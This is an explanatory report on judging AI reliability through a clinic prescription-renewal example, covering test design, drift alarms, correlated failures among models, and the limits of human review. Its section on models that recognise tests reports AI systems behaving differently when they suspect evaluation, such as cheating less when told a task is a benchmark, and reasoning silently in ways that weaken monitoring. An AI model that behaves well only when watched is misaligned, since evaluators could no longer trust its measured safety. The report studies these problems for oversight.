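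To guard against one kind of gradual decline, Congress requires a manufacturer using the 510(k) route to compare its new device with the earlier device as the FDA originally authorised it, not as later changed under a plan.

Change plans suit manufacturers that control their own models, but many products run on a language model that another company supplies over the internet. If the supplier changes the model without notice, the manufacturer can't test the change before it reaches patients, so a plan that requires testing first can't cover it.

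The manufacturer has more control if it runs the model on its own computers or if the supplier keeps a fixed version available. It could list "replace the base model" as a planned change and switch only after the new model passed its tests. But the FDA expects a plan to describe specific changes, and a manufacturer can say little about a model that doesn't exist yet. The supplier can also retire the fixed version before any replacement has passed, and the manufacturer would have to switch off its product or seek approval for something else. I think a plan could reasonably cover a replacement model if the contract guaranteed a long overlap between versions, but not if it let the supplier change the model at will.

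### Noticing a rise

Testing before each update doesn't help with new patients or changed laboratory reports, so the clinic network also has to watch the AI in use. Suppose it counts the misses in each batch of 150 hazardous requests, which takes about eight weeks, and raises an alarm if there are too many. The chance of an alarm in one batch depends on the true miss rate:

| True miss rate | Alarm at two misses | Alarm at three misses |
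| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2% (no change) | 3.7% | 0.4% |
| 0.6% | 23% | 6% |
| 2% | 80% | 58% |

The three-miss alarm would go off falsely about once every 40 years. If the failure rate rose to 2%, the alarm would take about three months on average to sound, and by then the AI would have missed about five hazardous requests. The two-miss alarm is faster but would go off falsely about once every four years. Neither alarm is much use for detecting a rise to 0.6%.

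A three-month delay may be tolerable here because only one miss in 20 causes serious harm. An alarm that goes off only after three failures is useless for a system whose first failure could be catastrophic.

All these figures assume that the network discovers every miss. If it discovers half, the chance that the three-miss alarm detects a rise to 2% in one batch falls from 58% to 19%. If it learns of a miss only when a patient is seriously harmed, the chance falls to about 1 in 2,000.

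Having people check every request for the AI's misses would cost $1.2 million a year, which is what the AI was supposed to save, and the reviewers would still overlook some. Checking a random 10% sample, the most that Utah's agreement requires in its final phase, would cost $120,000 a year but include only 100 hazardous requests a year, so the network would need 18 months to check 150.

Checking the riskiest requests would be more efficient. Suppose the 5% of requests involving the most drugs included half of all hazardous requests. Checking that 5% would cost $60,000 a year and cover 500 hazardous requests, though it wouldn't reveal a rise among the other patients.

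Clinics could also pool their results. Together, 500 networks of this size would receive 150 hazardous requests in less than three hours, so they could detect a bad update as soon as someone had checked the outcomes. Another option is to mix in old hazardous requests with known answers. Running 150 of them would cost $150 and might reveal a bad update the same day, but only if the AI treated them like real requests.

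### Models that recognise tests

AI models increasingly notice when they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, examines new models before release. According to *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, the institute found that in 96% of runs of one such test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that evaluators were reading its reasoning.

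Researchers often learn that a model suspects it is being tested by reading its written reasoning, which is becoming a poorer guide. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about six minutes. A model that can reason that much without writing it down could also recognise a test without mentioning it.

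Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, report that this recognition has already influenced the results of alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's own analysis of Mythos 5.2's internal workings. The analysis connected the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little idea of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

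A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line lowered the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers one task, chosen because a similar change of wording had been the most revealing in earlier tests.

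*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), by OpenAI researchers, reports a gap in the opposite direction. All six models studied did worse in safety tests than in similar real situations, where an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle during a long task. The gaps were largest for the models that most often stated the test's purpose incorrectly. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the correct purpose or a false one shifted its results substantially in opposite directions.

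These findings make it hard to correct a test result for the model's awareness of being tested, because the true failure rate could be higher or lower than the measured one. When a system behaves differently in tests than in use, a longer test estimates its failure rate in tests more precisely but doesn't show how much the rate in use differs. If the renewal AI's miss rate differed by the same factor as Fable 5.2's cheating, a tested rate of 0.2% would mean about 1% in use, no matter how many test requests the network had run.

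Knowing that it is being tested probably affects some of an AI's errors more than others. It won't help the AI read a faded letter that it can't make out. It matters more for things the AI can choose to do, such as reading a patient's whole record instead of the first page. It matters most if the AI's goals conflict with its operator's, as in Fudenberg and Liang's model, because the AI would then have a reason to behave well until the test was over.

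Developers are trying to make tests harder to tell apart from real use. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, an OpenAI paper, uses real conversations with identifying details removed to test how a new model would behave in them. In a post on long-running models, OpenAI describes pausing internal use of one after several incidents and building new tests from the failures it had observed. It found that improvement on those tests led to safer behaviour in use. Both approaches need records of real use, and OpenAI concedes in another post that outside evaluators generally can't get them because users' conversations are private.

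The clinic network is in a better position because it holds its own records. It could run a new version on live requests alongside its reviewers. Keeping the software and instructions the same would give the AI few clues about whether anyone would act on its answer.

### Which rules need the rate to last

How much a rise in the failure rate matters depends on the margin a rule leaves. If the renewal AI's miss rate rose from 0.2% to 2%, it would be ten times the severity-based limit, but it would still match the human reviewers' rate and be well below the 4.2% limit from the expected-cost rule.

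Whether a measured failure rate lasts therefore matters most to supporters of fixed limits, particularly where the limit is so low that nobody could detect a breach in time. A separate safety channel helps them because it can stay the same when the AI changes. The network's program of fixed drug lists, for example, would still catch 90% of hazards after a model update. But Zhao and colleagues caution that a major update can change which failures a safety channel has to catch, so the channel's past record may not fully apply afterward.

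Whether a measured failure rate lasts also matters to operators who widen an AI's autonomy in steps, because they base each step on its record in earlier ones. They could narrow the AI's authority after every major update and restore it as new results came in. Under the ALARP principle (keeping risk "as low as reasonably practicable"), monitoring has to pass the same cost test as any other precaution. The question doesn't matter to people who would refuse to delegate a task however reliable the AI was.

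Two kinds of record would do most to settle whether a measured failure rate lasts. Suppliers could publish failure rates on the same tasks before and after every update, which would show how often a new version is worse and give assessors a basis for choosing between 80% and 99%. Independent researchers with access to real use could compare failure rates there with test results for the same versions. If the two agreed across many models and tasks, a clinic could rely on a good test much as it does now. If they often differed, it would have to treat every test result as provisional and pay for continuous checks.

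## Do failures happen together?

Even if the renewal AI's miss rate stays at 0.2%, the clinic network doesn't know when the misses will come. It can cope with two a year, months apart. Several hundred in one month would be an emergency. Failures are correlated when they occur together more often than independent chance would produce, and this can happen in three ways:

- A system and its checker fail on the same case. If the AI and a second program both misread the same scanned letter, the second check doesn't help that patient.
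- Copies of one model fail at the same time. If 500 networks use the same AI, one bad update affects them all.
- Successive cases fail in a run. If a laboratory changes the units of its kidney tests, the AI may miss every kidney problem that laboratory finds until someone notices.

### Programs written separately

N-version programming is an old idea for making software more reliable. Several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. If each of three versions fails on 1 input in 1,000, and the failures are independent, two or more will fail together on about 3 inputs in a million.

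Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, for a simple anti-missile system that uses radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a trusted 28th program.

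Six of the programs never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. If the programs had failed independently at the observed rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 tests. This happened on 1,255 tests, about ten times as many, and on two of those tests, eight programs failed.

The students had been told not to discuss the work, and programs from both universities shared the same faults. For example, to check whether three points lie on a straight line, some students tested for an angle of zero and forgot about 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson blamed gaps in the students' knowledge of geometry, not the specification. They warned that the result came from one small program and didn't show that N-version programming never works.

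In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. They tried 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 tests. In a million further tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with 115 expected. The most common mistake was to use the circle through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle containing them.

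Voting still helped, reducing the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. But one very bad program accounts for more than half of that 387, and the other 47 averaged about 173. Voting works well when one program fails in its own way, but it can't correct a mistake that two of the three share.

### Inputs that are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how programs written separately could fail together. Let θ be the share of all the programs people might write that would fail on a given input. The chance that two programs picked at random both fail on that input is θ². Averaged over all inputs, this gives

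chance that both fail = (average θ)² + variance of θ

The independence assumption leaves out the variance in difficulty across inputs. It is correct only if every input is equally difficult, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications.

Suppose 10% of the clinic network's hazardous requests are hard, perhaps because the warning appears only in a doctor's notes. Each checker misses 20% of the hard requests and none of the others, or 2% overall. Two checkers would then both miss 4% of the hard requests (20% of 20%), which is 0.4% of all hazardous requests. That is ten times the 0.04% they would both miss if their misses were independent across all hazardous requests. The network would let through four hazardous requests a year instead of one every two or three years, exceeding its 0.2% limit.

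The same problem affects the network's plan to meet that limit by pairing the reviewers, who miss 2%, with an AI that misses 10%. If the reviewers' misses all come from the hard tenth, and the AI misses exactly that tenth, the two together still miss 2%, the same as the reviewers alone.

Adding more versions of a program helps less than it would if the versions failed independently. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, the average program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000. Reaching a failure rate below one in a billion by majority vote would take five versions if failures were independent, but 17 if some inputs are harder than others to the degree Eckhardt and Lee assumed. On inputs where most programs fail, adding voters makes a wrong majority more likely.

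The formula describes programs picked at random. A particular pair can fail together less often than two independent programs would if each handles the inputs the other fails on, so it makes sense to choose a checker that is accurate and has different weaknesses from the system it checks.

### The common-cause factor

Functional safety engineers usually allow for shared failures with a single number, the common-cause factor β. This is the share of a device's dangerous failures whose cause would also disable its backup. If each of two devices fails on a share p of demands, then roughly

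chance that both fail = βp + [(1 − β)p]²

Suppose a reactor has two pressure sensors that each fail on 1 demand in 100. If they failed independently, both would fail on 1 demand in 10,000. If 5% of failures have a shared cause, such as a blocked pipe or a bad calibration, both fail on about 1 in 1,700. A third sensor would barely improve on that, because the same blocked pipe would disable all three.

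IEC 61508 includes a scoring method for estimating β, which lowers the estimate for measures such as physical separation and different designs. For hardware, the result is usually between about 1% and 10%. The two checkers in the renewal example would need a β of about 19%. For bugs in identical copies of a program, β is close to 100%, since every copy has the same bugs. Popov, Strigini and Romanovsky note in *Choosing Effective Methods for Design Diversity* that nuclear plants therefore commonly use parallel protection channels with different designs.

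### Shared errors among language models

AI companies train their models on much of the same text, so models from different companies may fail on the same inputs. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 349 models on one set of multiple-choice questions and 71 models on another, Helm. They measured how often two models picked the same wrong answer when both were wrong. They also simulated a job market in which each of 20 firms used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter.

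*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families as judges. Each model had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one most of 100 people had chosen.

| Measurement | Expected without correlation | Observed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong (Helm) | 33% | 60% |
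| The same, for the set with 349 models | 13% | 42% |
| Applicants whom all 20 firms reject | 0.3% | About 20% |
| Questions that all nine judges get wrong, out of 1,000 | Fewer than 1 | 51 |

Some of the applicants may have deserved rejection everywhere, so the third row isn't purely a measure of error. The clinic network needs to know how often two checkers are wrong about the same request. The first two rows instead show how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Two checkers that both miss a hazardous request always give the same wrong answer, because there is only one way to miss it.

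Kohli measured this too. The average correlation between two judges' errors, φ, was 0.39 on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that they always err together. The number of independent votes that n judges are worth is

n / [1 + (n − 1)φ]

The nine judges are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and adding more similar judges could not raise that number above 2.6. The panel was right on 72.0% of the questions, and its best member was right on 71.8%. On two other sets of questions, the best member beat the panel.

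With a correlation of 0.39, two checkers that each miss 2% of hazardous requests would both miss about 0.8% of them, which is 20 times the rate if their misses were independent. But Kohli deliberately included many questions on which people disagree, and each judge was "wrong" on roughly a third of them. Some of those errors may be reasonable readings of an ambiguous sentence. The correlation could be higher or lower for missed drug interactions.

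Using better models may not prevent shared failures. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured how much the mistakes of 130 models overlapped, beyond the overlap expected by chance given their accuracy. They grouped the models by accuracy and compared each one only with models from other developers. The overlap was larger among the more accurate models, and differences in question difficulty explained little of this. Kim and colleagues also found that mistakes were more correlated among accurate models.

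Shared errors also distort tests in which one model grades another, because a judge that makes the same mistake as the model it is grading will mark the wrong answer as correct. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the answers of 39 others and found that all nine gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after adjusting for accuracy. One Qwen judge rated a smaller Qwen model 71% correct and a Llama model 67%, although on a multiple-choice version of the test the Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. The clinic network could therefore underestimate the miss rate if it used a second model to check the renewal AI's answers.

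Both studies date from 2025, but later work has found similar patterns. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a different kind of AI judge and found that the language models repeated nearly all of the confident errors made by one judge of that kind. The results don't show whether the cause was shared training, unstated conventions or disagreement among the human raters.

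Asking one model several times is even less useful than asking several models. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had 15 small models make rough numerical estimates. The errors in two answers had a correlation of 0.91 when the answers came from the same model and 0.59 when they came from different models. By Kohli's formula, 30 answers from one model are worth about 1.1 independent answers.

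*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a similar difference in programming. Twelve models wrote solutions to 224 problems. Voting among five solutions from different models achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have given, compared with 24% for five from the same model. Failures overlapped more on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size. This is a bad sign for safety checks, where unusual cases often matter most.

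### The San Francisco stoppages

On 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and many of Waymo's robotaxis stopped in the road. A witness told Fortune (2025) that there were five at the intersection outside his apartment. According to Mission Local (2025), Waymo announced shortly after 7 p.m. that it had suspended service, and the cars returned the next afternoon.

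Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation before proceeding. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that Saturday. So many requested confirmation at once that a backlog built up, and some cars blocked traffic while they waited. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also knocked out cellular networks, which Waymo's account doesn't mention.

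A backlog like this can start suddenly. Suppose ten remote workers can answer 600 requests an hour, and 500 cars each normally send one an hour, so the workers keep up. If a power cut makes each car send four an hour, 2,000 requests arrive and the backlog grows by 1,400 an hour. Within an hour, a new request has to wait more than two hours. Each car is following a cautious rule that works well when only a few cars need help.

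A failure rate per intersection would not show this. If only 1% of the 7,000 crossings had ended in a long stop, the rate might look acceptable, but there would have been 70 stoppages in one day. Axios points out that after an earthquake or during a fire, hundreds of frozen robotaxis could block the emergency services. Waymo responded with updates that give its cars information about power cuts, so they can cross more decisively. It sends these updates to the whole fleet, so a mistake in an update could also affect every car.

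### Failures that come in runs

Runs of failures make test results misleading. A reactor's protection system may have to act only once every few months, so *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) considers it reasonable to treat those occasions as independent. That assumption may not hold for the clinic network's requests, which arrive all day, often from the same clinics and laboratories.

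Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use a model with two numbers: the failure rate x and the chance λ that one failure follows another. The chance of n successes in a row is

(1 − x) × [1 − (1 − λ)x/(1 − x)]ⁿ⁻¹

If misses are independent, an AI that misses 2% of hazardous requests has a 5% chance of passing the clinic network's test of 149. If its misses come in runs of ten on average (λ = 0.9), the chance is 72%. The AI still misses 2% overall, but the gaps between runs are so long that the whole test can easily fall within a gap.

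The network can reduce this problem by spreading the test over many clinics, drugs and months, but the test may still miss whatever event sets off a run of failures.

### The same average with a different risk

Suppose one AI misses two of its 1,000 hazardous requests a year, at random. Another normally misses none, but each year it has a 1 in 500 chance of a fault that makes it miss all 1,000. Both average two misses and 0.1 serious harms a year, which comes to $100,000 under the expected-cost rule.

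| | Scattered misses | Rare total failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average serious harms a year | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance of 50 serious harms in a year | Practically none | 1 in 500 |
| Chance of passing the 18-month test for the 0.2% limit | 5% | 99.7% |

The AI that can fail totally is much more likely to pass the test. Its failure would also be harder to cope with, since 50 injured patients could bankrupt the network. But each patient's risk is the same with either AI, and an injury is no worse for a patient when 49 others are injured too. Someone who cares only about individual risk therefore has no reason to prefer scattered misses.

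Some regulators set a separate limit on large accidents, such as HSE's limit of once in 5,000 years for accidents that kill 50 or more people. They can extend such a limit to accidents of other sizes by drawing a line on a graph of deaths against frequency. On a proportional line, an accident that kills ten times as many people has to be ten times rarer. On a steeper line, it has to be more than ten times rarer.

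If one serious harm in ten is fatal, as in the ALARP calculation, a total failure at one network would kill five people. A proportional line through HSE's limit would allow that once in 500 years, which is exactly how often the AI would fail. But if 500 networks used the same AI and it failed at all of them together, 2,500 people would die. The line would allow that once in 250,000 years, so an AI that failed this way once in 500 years would exceed it by a factor of 500.

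Scattered misses would never reach the limit on large accidents, even though they would kill an average of five people a year across the 500 networks. So there also has to be a limit on the average number of deaths.

Applying this to AI would also require a new definition of an accident. HSE was thinking of explosions and toxic releases, which happen in one place, but a bad model update could injure people in hundreds of towns over several weeks. The regulator would have to count every injury from the same fault as part of one accident, or the limit would never apply.

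### Diversity, staged release and volume caps

Using different models can reduce shared failures, but the benefit depends on how the clinic network combines their answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, but at least one model was right on 98.4%. Someone answering a legal quiz wouldn't know which model to believe. The clinic network doesn't need to know, because it can send a request to a doctor if any model objects. This would cause more needless referrals, which cost $12 each.

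A second AI can be worth buying even if its errors are strongly correlated with the first one's. Suppose each misses 2%, with Kohli's correlation of 0.39. Adding the second cuts the misses from 20 a year to about eight, which prevents about $600,000 of expected harm for $100,000. If their errors were independent, it would prevent about $980,000. Even with the correlation, the network should buy the second AI unless needless referrals would cost more than the roughly $500,000 net benefit.

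The network should choose its second model by measuring which models fail on different cases from the first. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) selected groups of models by an estimate of how differently they produce their answers. These groups gave the same wrong answer only slightly less often than other groups of similar ability, and the difference could be due to chance. Nogueira and colleagues measured the overlap in failures directly, and the pair of models with the least overlap achieved 69% of the possible gain from voting among five solutions. But no combination they tested beat the best single model, so a network with one much better model may gain little by adding weaker voters.

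Staged release limits the damage from a bad update. If an update made the AI miss every hazardous request, it would miss about 9,600 in a week across 500 networks, causing about 480 serious harms. If only five networks received the update in the first week, it would cause about five serious harms that week. Staging works only if someone notices the misses before the next stage. It also doesn't protect against outside events. Waymo's cars had been on the road for years before the power cut, and a new drug interaction would affect every network on the day doctors began to prescribe the drug.

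A volume cap protects against outside events because it limits how much work depends on one system. If the AI could handle no more than a fifth of the network's requests, a total failure lasting a year would cause 10 serious harms instead of 50, as long as whatever handled the rest didn't fail too. The cap also reduces the savings from using the AI. A regulator could instead limit how many networks use the same model. If the networks were split evenly among ten independent models, failures would be more frequent, but each would affect only a tenth of the networks. The average harm would stay the same, and the worst case would be much smaller.

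Every cap needs a fallback with enough capacity. If the renewal AI shut down, about 270 requests a day would go back to doctors. A network that had dismissed its reviewers would have a backlog like Waymo's.

### Measuring failures that overlap

Correlation matters most to anyone who relies on several safeguards to meet a strict limit, because multiplying their failure rates as if they were independent can make the system look 10 or 20 times safer than it is. It also matters under ALARP, because a check that repeats the AI's mistakes prevents less harm for the same price. Anyone comparing the AI with people needs to consider how each fails as well as how often, because a hundred copies of an AI could easily make the same mistake at once, which a hundred human reviewers are unlikely to do. Someone comparing expected costs can ignore whether failures cluster if costs rise in proportion to the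 number of failures, but still needs the correct joint failure rate.

The network can't tell whether its checkers fail together by watching how often they agree. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) proves that, without further assumptions, checkers' scores alone can't reveal an error they all share. Someone has to find the right answers another way, such as by following up on patients.

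With those answers, it is fairly easy to estimate how often two checkers miss the same requests. Suppose the network collects 20 hazardous requests that the AI missed and gives them to a checker that misses 2% of hazardous requests overall. If the checker's failures are independent of the AI's, it will probably miss none or one. It would miss about four in the example with hard requests, and about eight with Kohli's correlation. One year of well-documented misses could show roughly how much the second check helps.

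Rare total failures would take far longer to measure. To show with 95% confidence that they happen no more than once every 500 years on average, someone would need about 1,500 system-years without one. Five hundred networks could collect that in three years if their AIs failed independently. If they all used the same model, an event that disabled one could disable them all, and the networks' combined record might be worth little more than three system-years.

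## Does human review make up for unreliable AI?

Many organisations deal with doubts about an AI system by having a person approve its output. Zanardelli (2025) observes in *Navigating the safe harbor paradox in human-machine systems* that decision-makers often assume such oversight is a safe harbour. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems, 74% of which relied mainly on people to evaluate their work.

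The arithmetic behind the assumption is simple. An error gets through only if the AI makes it and the reviewer overlooks it, so

combined miss rate = AI's miss rate × share of its misses that reviewers overlook

If the renewal AI misses 2% of hazardous requests, or 20 a year, reviewers have to catch 18 of those 20 (90%) to meet the 0.2% limit. That sounds easy for people who catch 98% of hazards when they work alone.

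However, reviewing every request would cost $1.2 million a year, which is more than the AI saves and more than the $1 million of harm its misses cause. The expected-cost rule would therefore reject even perfect review. Under ALARP with a factor of 2, the network would have to pay for review if reviewers caught at least 60% of the misses, so the case for review depends on how many they catch when the AI has just told them that a request is safe.

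### How often people catch wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation without checking it independently. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, who found this bias in aviation, medicine and the military and attributed it to how people divide their attention.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes one of the largest measured effects, from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

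Training people to use AI doesn't stop its errors from misleading them. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI each diagnosed six written cases. Half could consult unaltered advice from ChatGPT-4o, and half could consult advice with errors planted in three of the cases. The first group scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and the second 73.3%, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. If the errors didn't affect scores on the other three cases, they lowered scores on the altered ones by about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT at all.

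Citations can make wrong advice more persuasive. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions, then saw an AI's answer with its sources and decided whether to change their own. Overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, but in the 48 cases where a physician was right and the AI was wrong, the physician kept the right answer only 65% of the time. Physicians who thought a source supported the AI's wrong answer kept their own in 8 of 23 cases, compared with 23 of 25 when they saw no support. These numbers are small, and the questions with convincing sources may have been harder.

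Another study, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), collected 560 AI-supported estimates from medical experts of the share of tumour cells in tissue samples. The experts switched to the AI's side of an important threshold 67 times, and more than half of those switches (38) turned a correct answer into a wrong one. Time pressure didn't make these harmful switches more common, but it appeared to make the resulting errors larger.

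The table applies some of these rates to the renewal AI's 20 misses:

| Source of the catch rate | AI misses caught | Misses left per year | Combined miss rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reviewers without AI | 98% | 0.4 | 0.04% |
| Rate needed for the limit | 90% | 2 | 0.2% |
| Chanda and colleagues, all wrong answers | 65% | 7 | 0.7% |
| Chanda and colleagues, wrong answers with apparent support | 35% | 13 | 1.3% |
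| Dratsch and colleagues, least experienced readers | 20% | 16 | 1.6% |

Rates for skin conditions and mammograms may not carry over to prescriptions. The experiments also probably overstate how well reviewers would do in practice, because errors were much more common in them. The planted errors affected 30% of the later mammograms and half the diagnostic cases, whereas the renewal AI would wrongly approve about one request in 5,000. A reviewer who read 100 requests a day would see one of these errors about every 50 working days. If the AI missed only 0.2% of hazards, the gap would be 500 working days, or about two years. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) notes that people watching for a signal detect it less reliably as it gets rarer and the watch gets longer. On the other hand, participants in an experiment may be less careful than real reviewers because they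 know that no patient will suffer from their mistakes.

Reviewers may not notice that they have stopped checking properly. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks to do with an AI agent. Sometimes the agent's code was correct, sometimes it failed visibly, and sometimes it had a defect that the automatic checks didn't detect. Participants readily identified the visible failures but often missed the undetected defects while feeling highly confident. Many had made only general checks that couldn't have revealed the defect.

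### Teams that do worse than one member

The broadest evidence on people working with AI is a meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* It covers 370 measured effects from 106 experiments between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people and AI together performed significantly worse than the better of the two alone. According to MIT Sloan, combinations were most promising where people outperformed the AI and in tasks that involved creating content.

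Newer medical studies have had similar results. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave its opinion first or second, but didn't clearly do better than the AI alone. Medical Economics reports that a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies reached a similar conclusion, and that highly trained experts are especially prone to overriding good algorithmic advice.

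These results don't show that review would increase the renewal AI's misses. A team can do worse than its AI because people overrule correct answers, but a reviewer who can only stop renewals can't turn a hazard the AI caught into a miss. At worst, such a reviewer costs $12 and sends safe requests to a doctor. The network would lose this protection if it let reviewers dismiss the AI's warnings.

### Paying people to stay alert

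An article from the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative summarises a result that Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon call the human-AI contracting paradox. As an AI gets more reliable, an employer has to pay reviewers more to stay attentive, because their effort rarely makes a difference. The employer may then delay adopting the AI, use it without review and accept some failures, or choose a less reliable AI that keeps reviewers engaged.

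Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a more general version. In their model, the AI errs with probability p and the reviewer chooses how much effort to make. The employer can't see that effort, only whether the final answers are correct. A reviewer who makes no effort is still right with probability 1 − p. Effort that catches a share q of the errors raises this probability by only pq, which shrinks as the AI improves.

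Suppose reading a renewal carefully takes $5 worth of extra effort compared with approving it without a careful read, and catches 90% of the AI's misses. If the AI misses a hazard in one of every 5,000 requests, careful reading changes the result about once in 5,600. For a reviewer who cared only about money, the effort would be worthwhile only if catching a missed hazard were worth at least about $28,000 to them. If the AI missed a tenth as many hazards, that figure would rise to about $280,000.

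An employer can't fine reviewers that much, and the model doesn't allow negative pay, so the incentive has to be a bonus for correct results. Reviewers would collect that bonus on almost every request even if they checked nothing. Yin and colleagues show that if pay is proportional to correct results, the expected payment must grow at least as fast as 1/p as the AI's error rate p falls. More complicated rules based on accuracy might slow that growth but can't stop it.

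The result is a reason to doubt that a better AI always leads to fewer errors. If the renewal AI's miss rate fell from 2% to 1% and the reviewers' catch rate fell from 90% to 80%, the combined miss rate would stay at 0.2%.

In a field experiment with similar results, *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés, some with the help of AI. The blogger Collins calculates in *Human-AI collaboration* that recruiters were right 72.3% of the time without AI, 75.4% with an AI that was 75% accurate, and 74.4% with one that was 85% accurate. The differences are small, but the better AI alone would have been right about ten percentage points more often than the recruiters who used it.

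Doctors have reasons besides pay to be careful, including concern for their patients and the risk of losing their licences, so the paradox should be weaker for them than in the model. According to the Wharton article, though, professional norms may not be enough when an AI rarely fails.

Yin and colleagues propose planting errors and paying reviewers a bonus for each one they catch. If the network planted an error in one request in 100, a bonus of about $560 would cover the $5 of effort. The bonuses would average $5 a request however reliable the AI became, and the network could take that out of the $12 it already pays. The planted errors have to look like the AI's own, or reviewers will learn to spot them and ignore everything else.

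### More output than people can review

Even willing reviewers run out of time if an AI produces work faster than they can read it. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests per engineer with AI. (A pull request is a proposed code change, which colleagues usually review before it takes effect.)

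| | Before | By April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pull requests, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 3.1 |
| Developers acting as reviewers, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The load on each reviewer doubled. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before. Together, the figures imply that the number of changes no human had reviewed rose about ninefold.

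The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise. This could mean that the AI's code was good, that automated reviewers caught its faults, or that human review had never prevented many reversals. He and colleagues warn that the reversal rate misses many defects and doesn't measure how hard the code will be to maintain. They found no evidence of a sudden drop in quality but can't rule out some decline.

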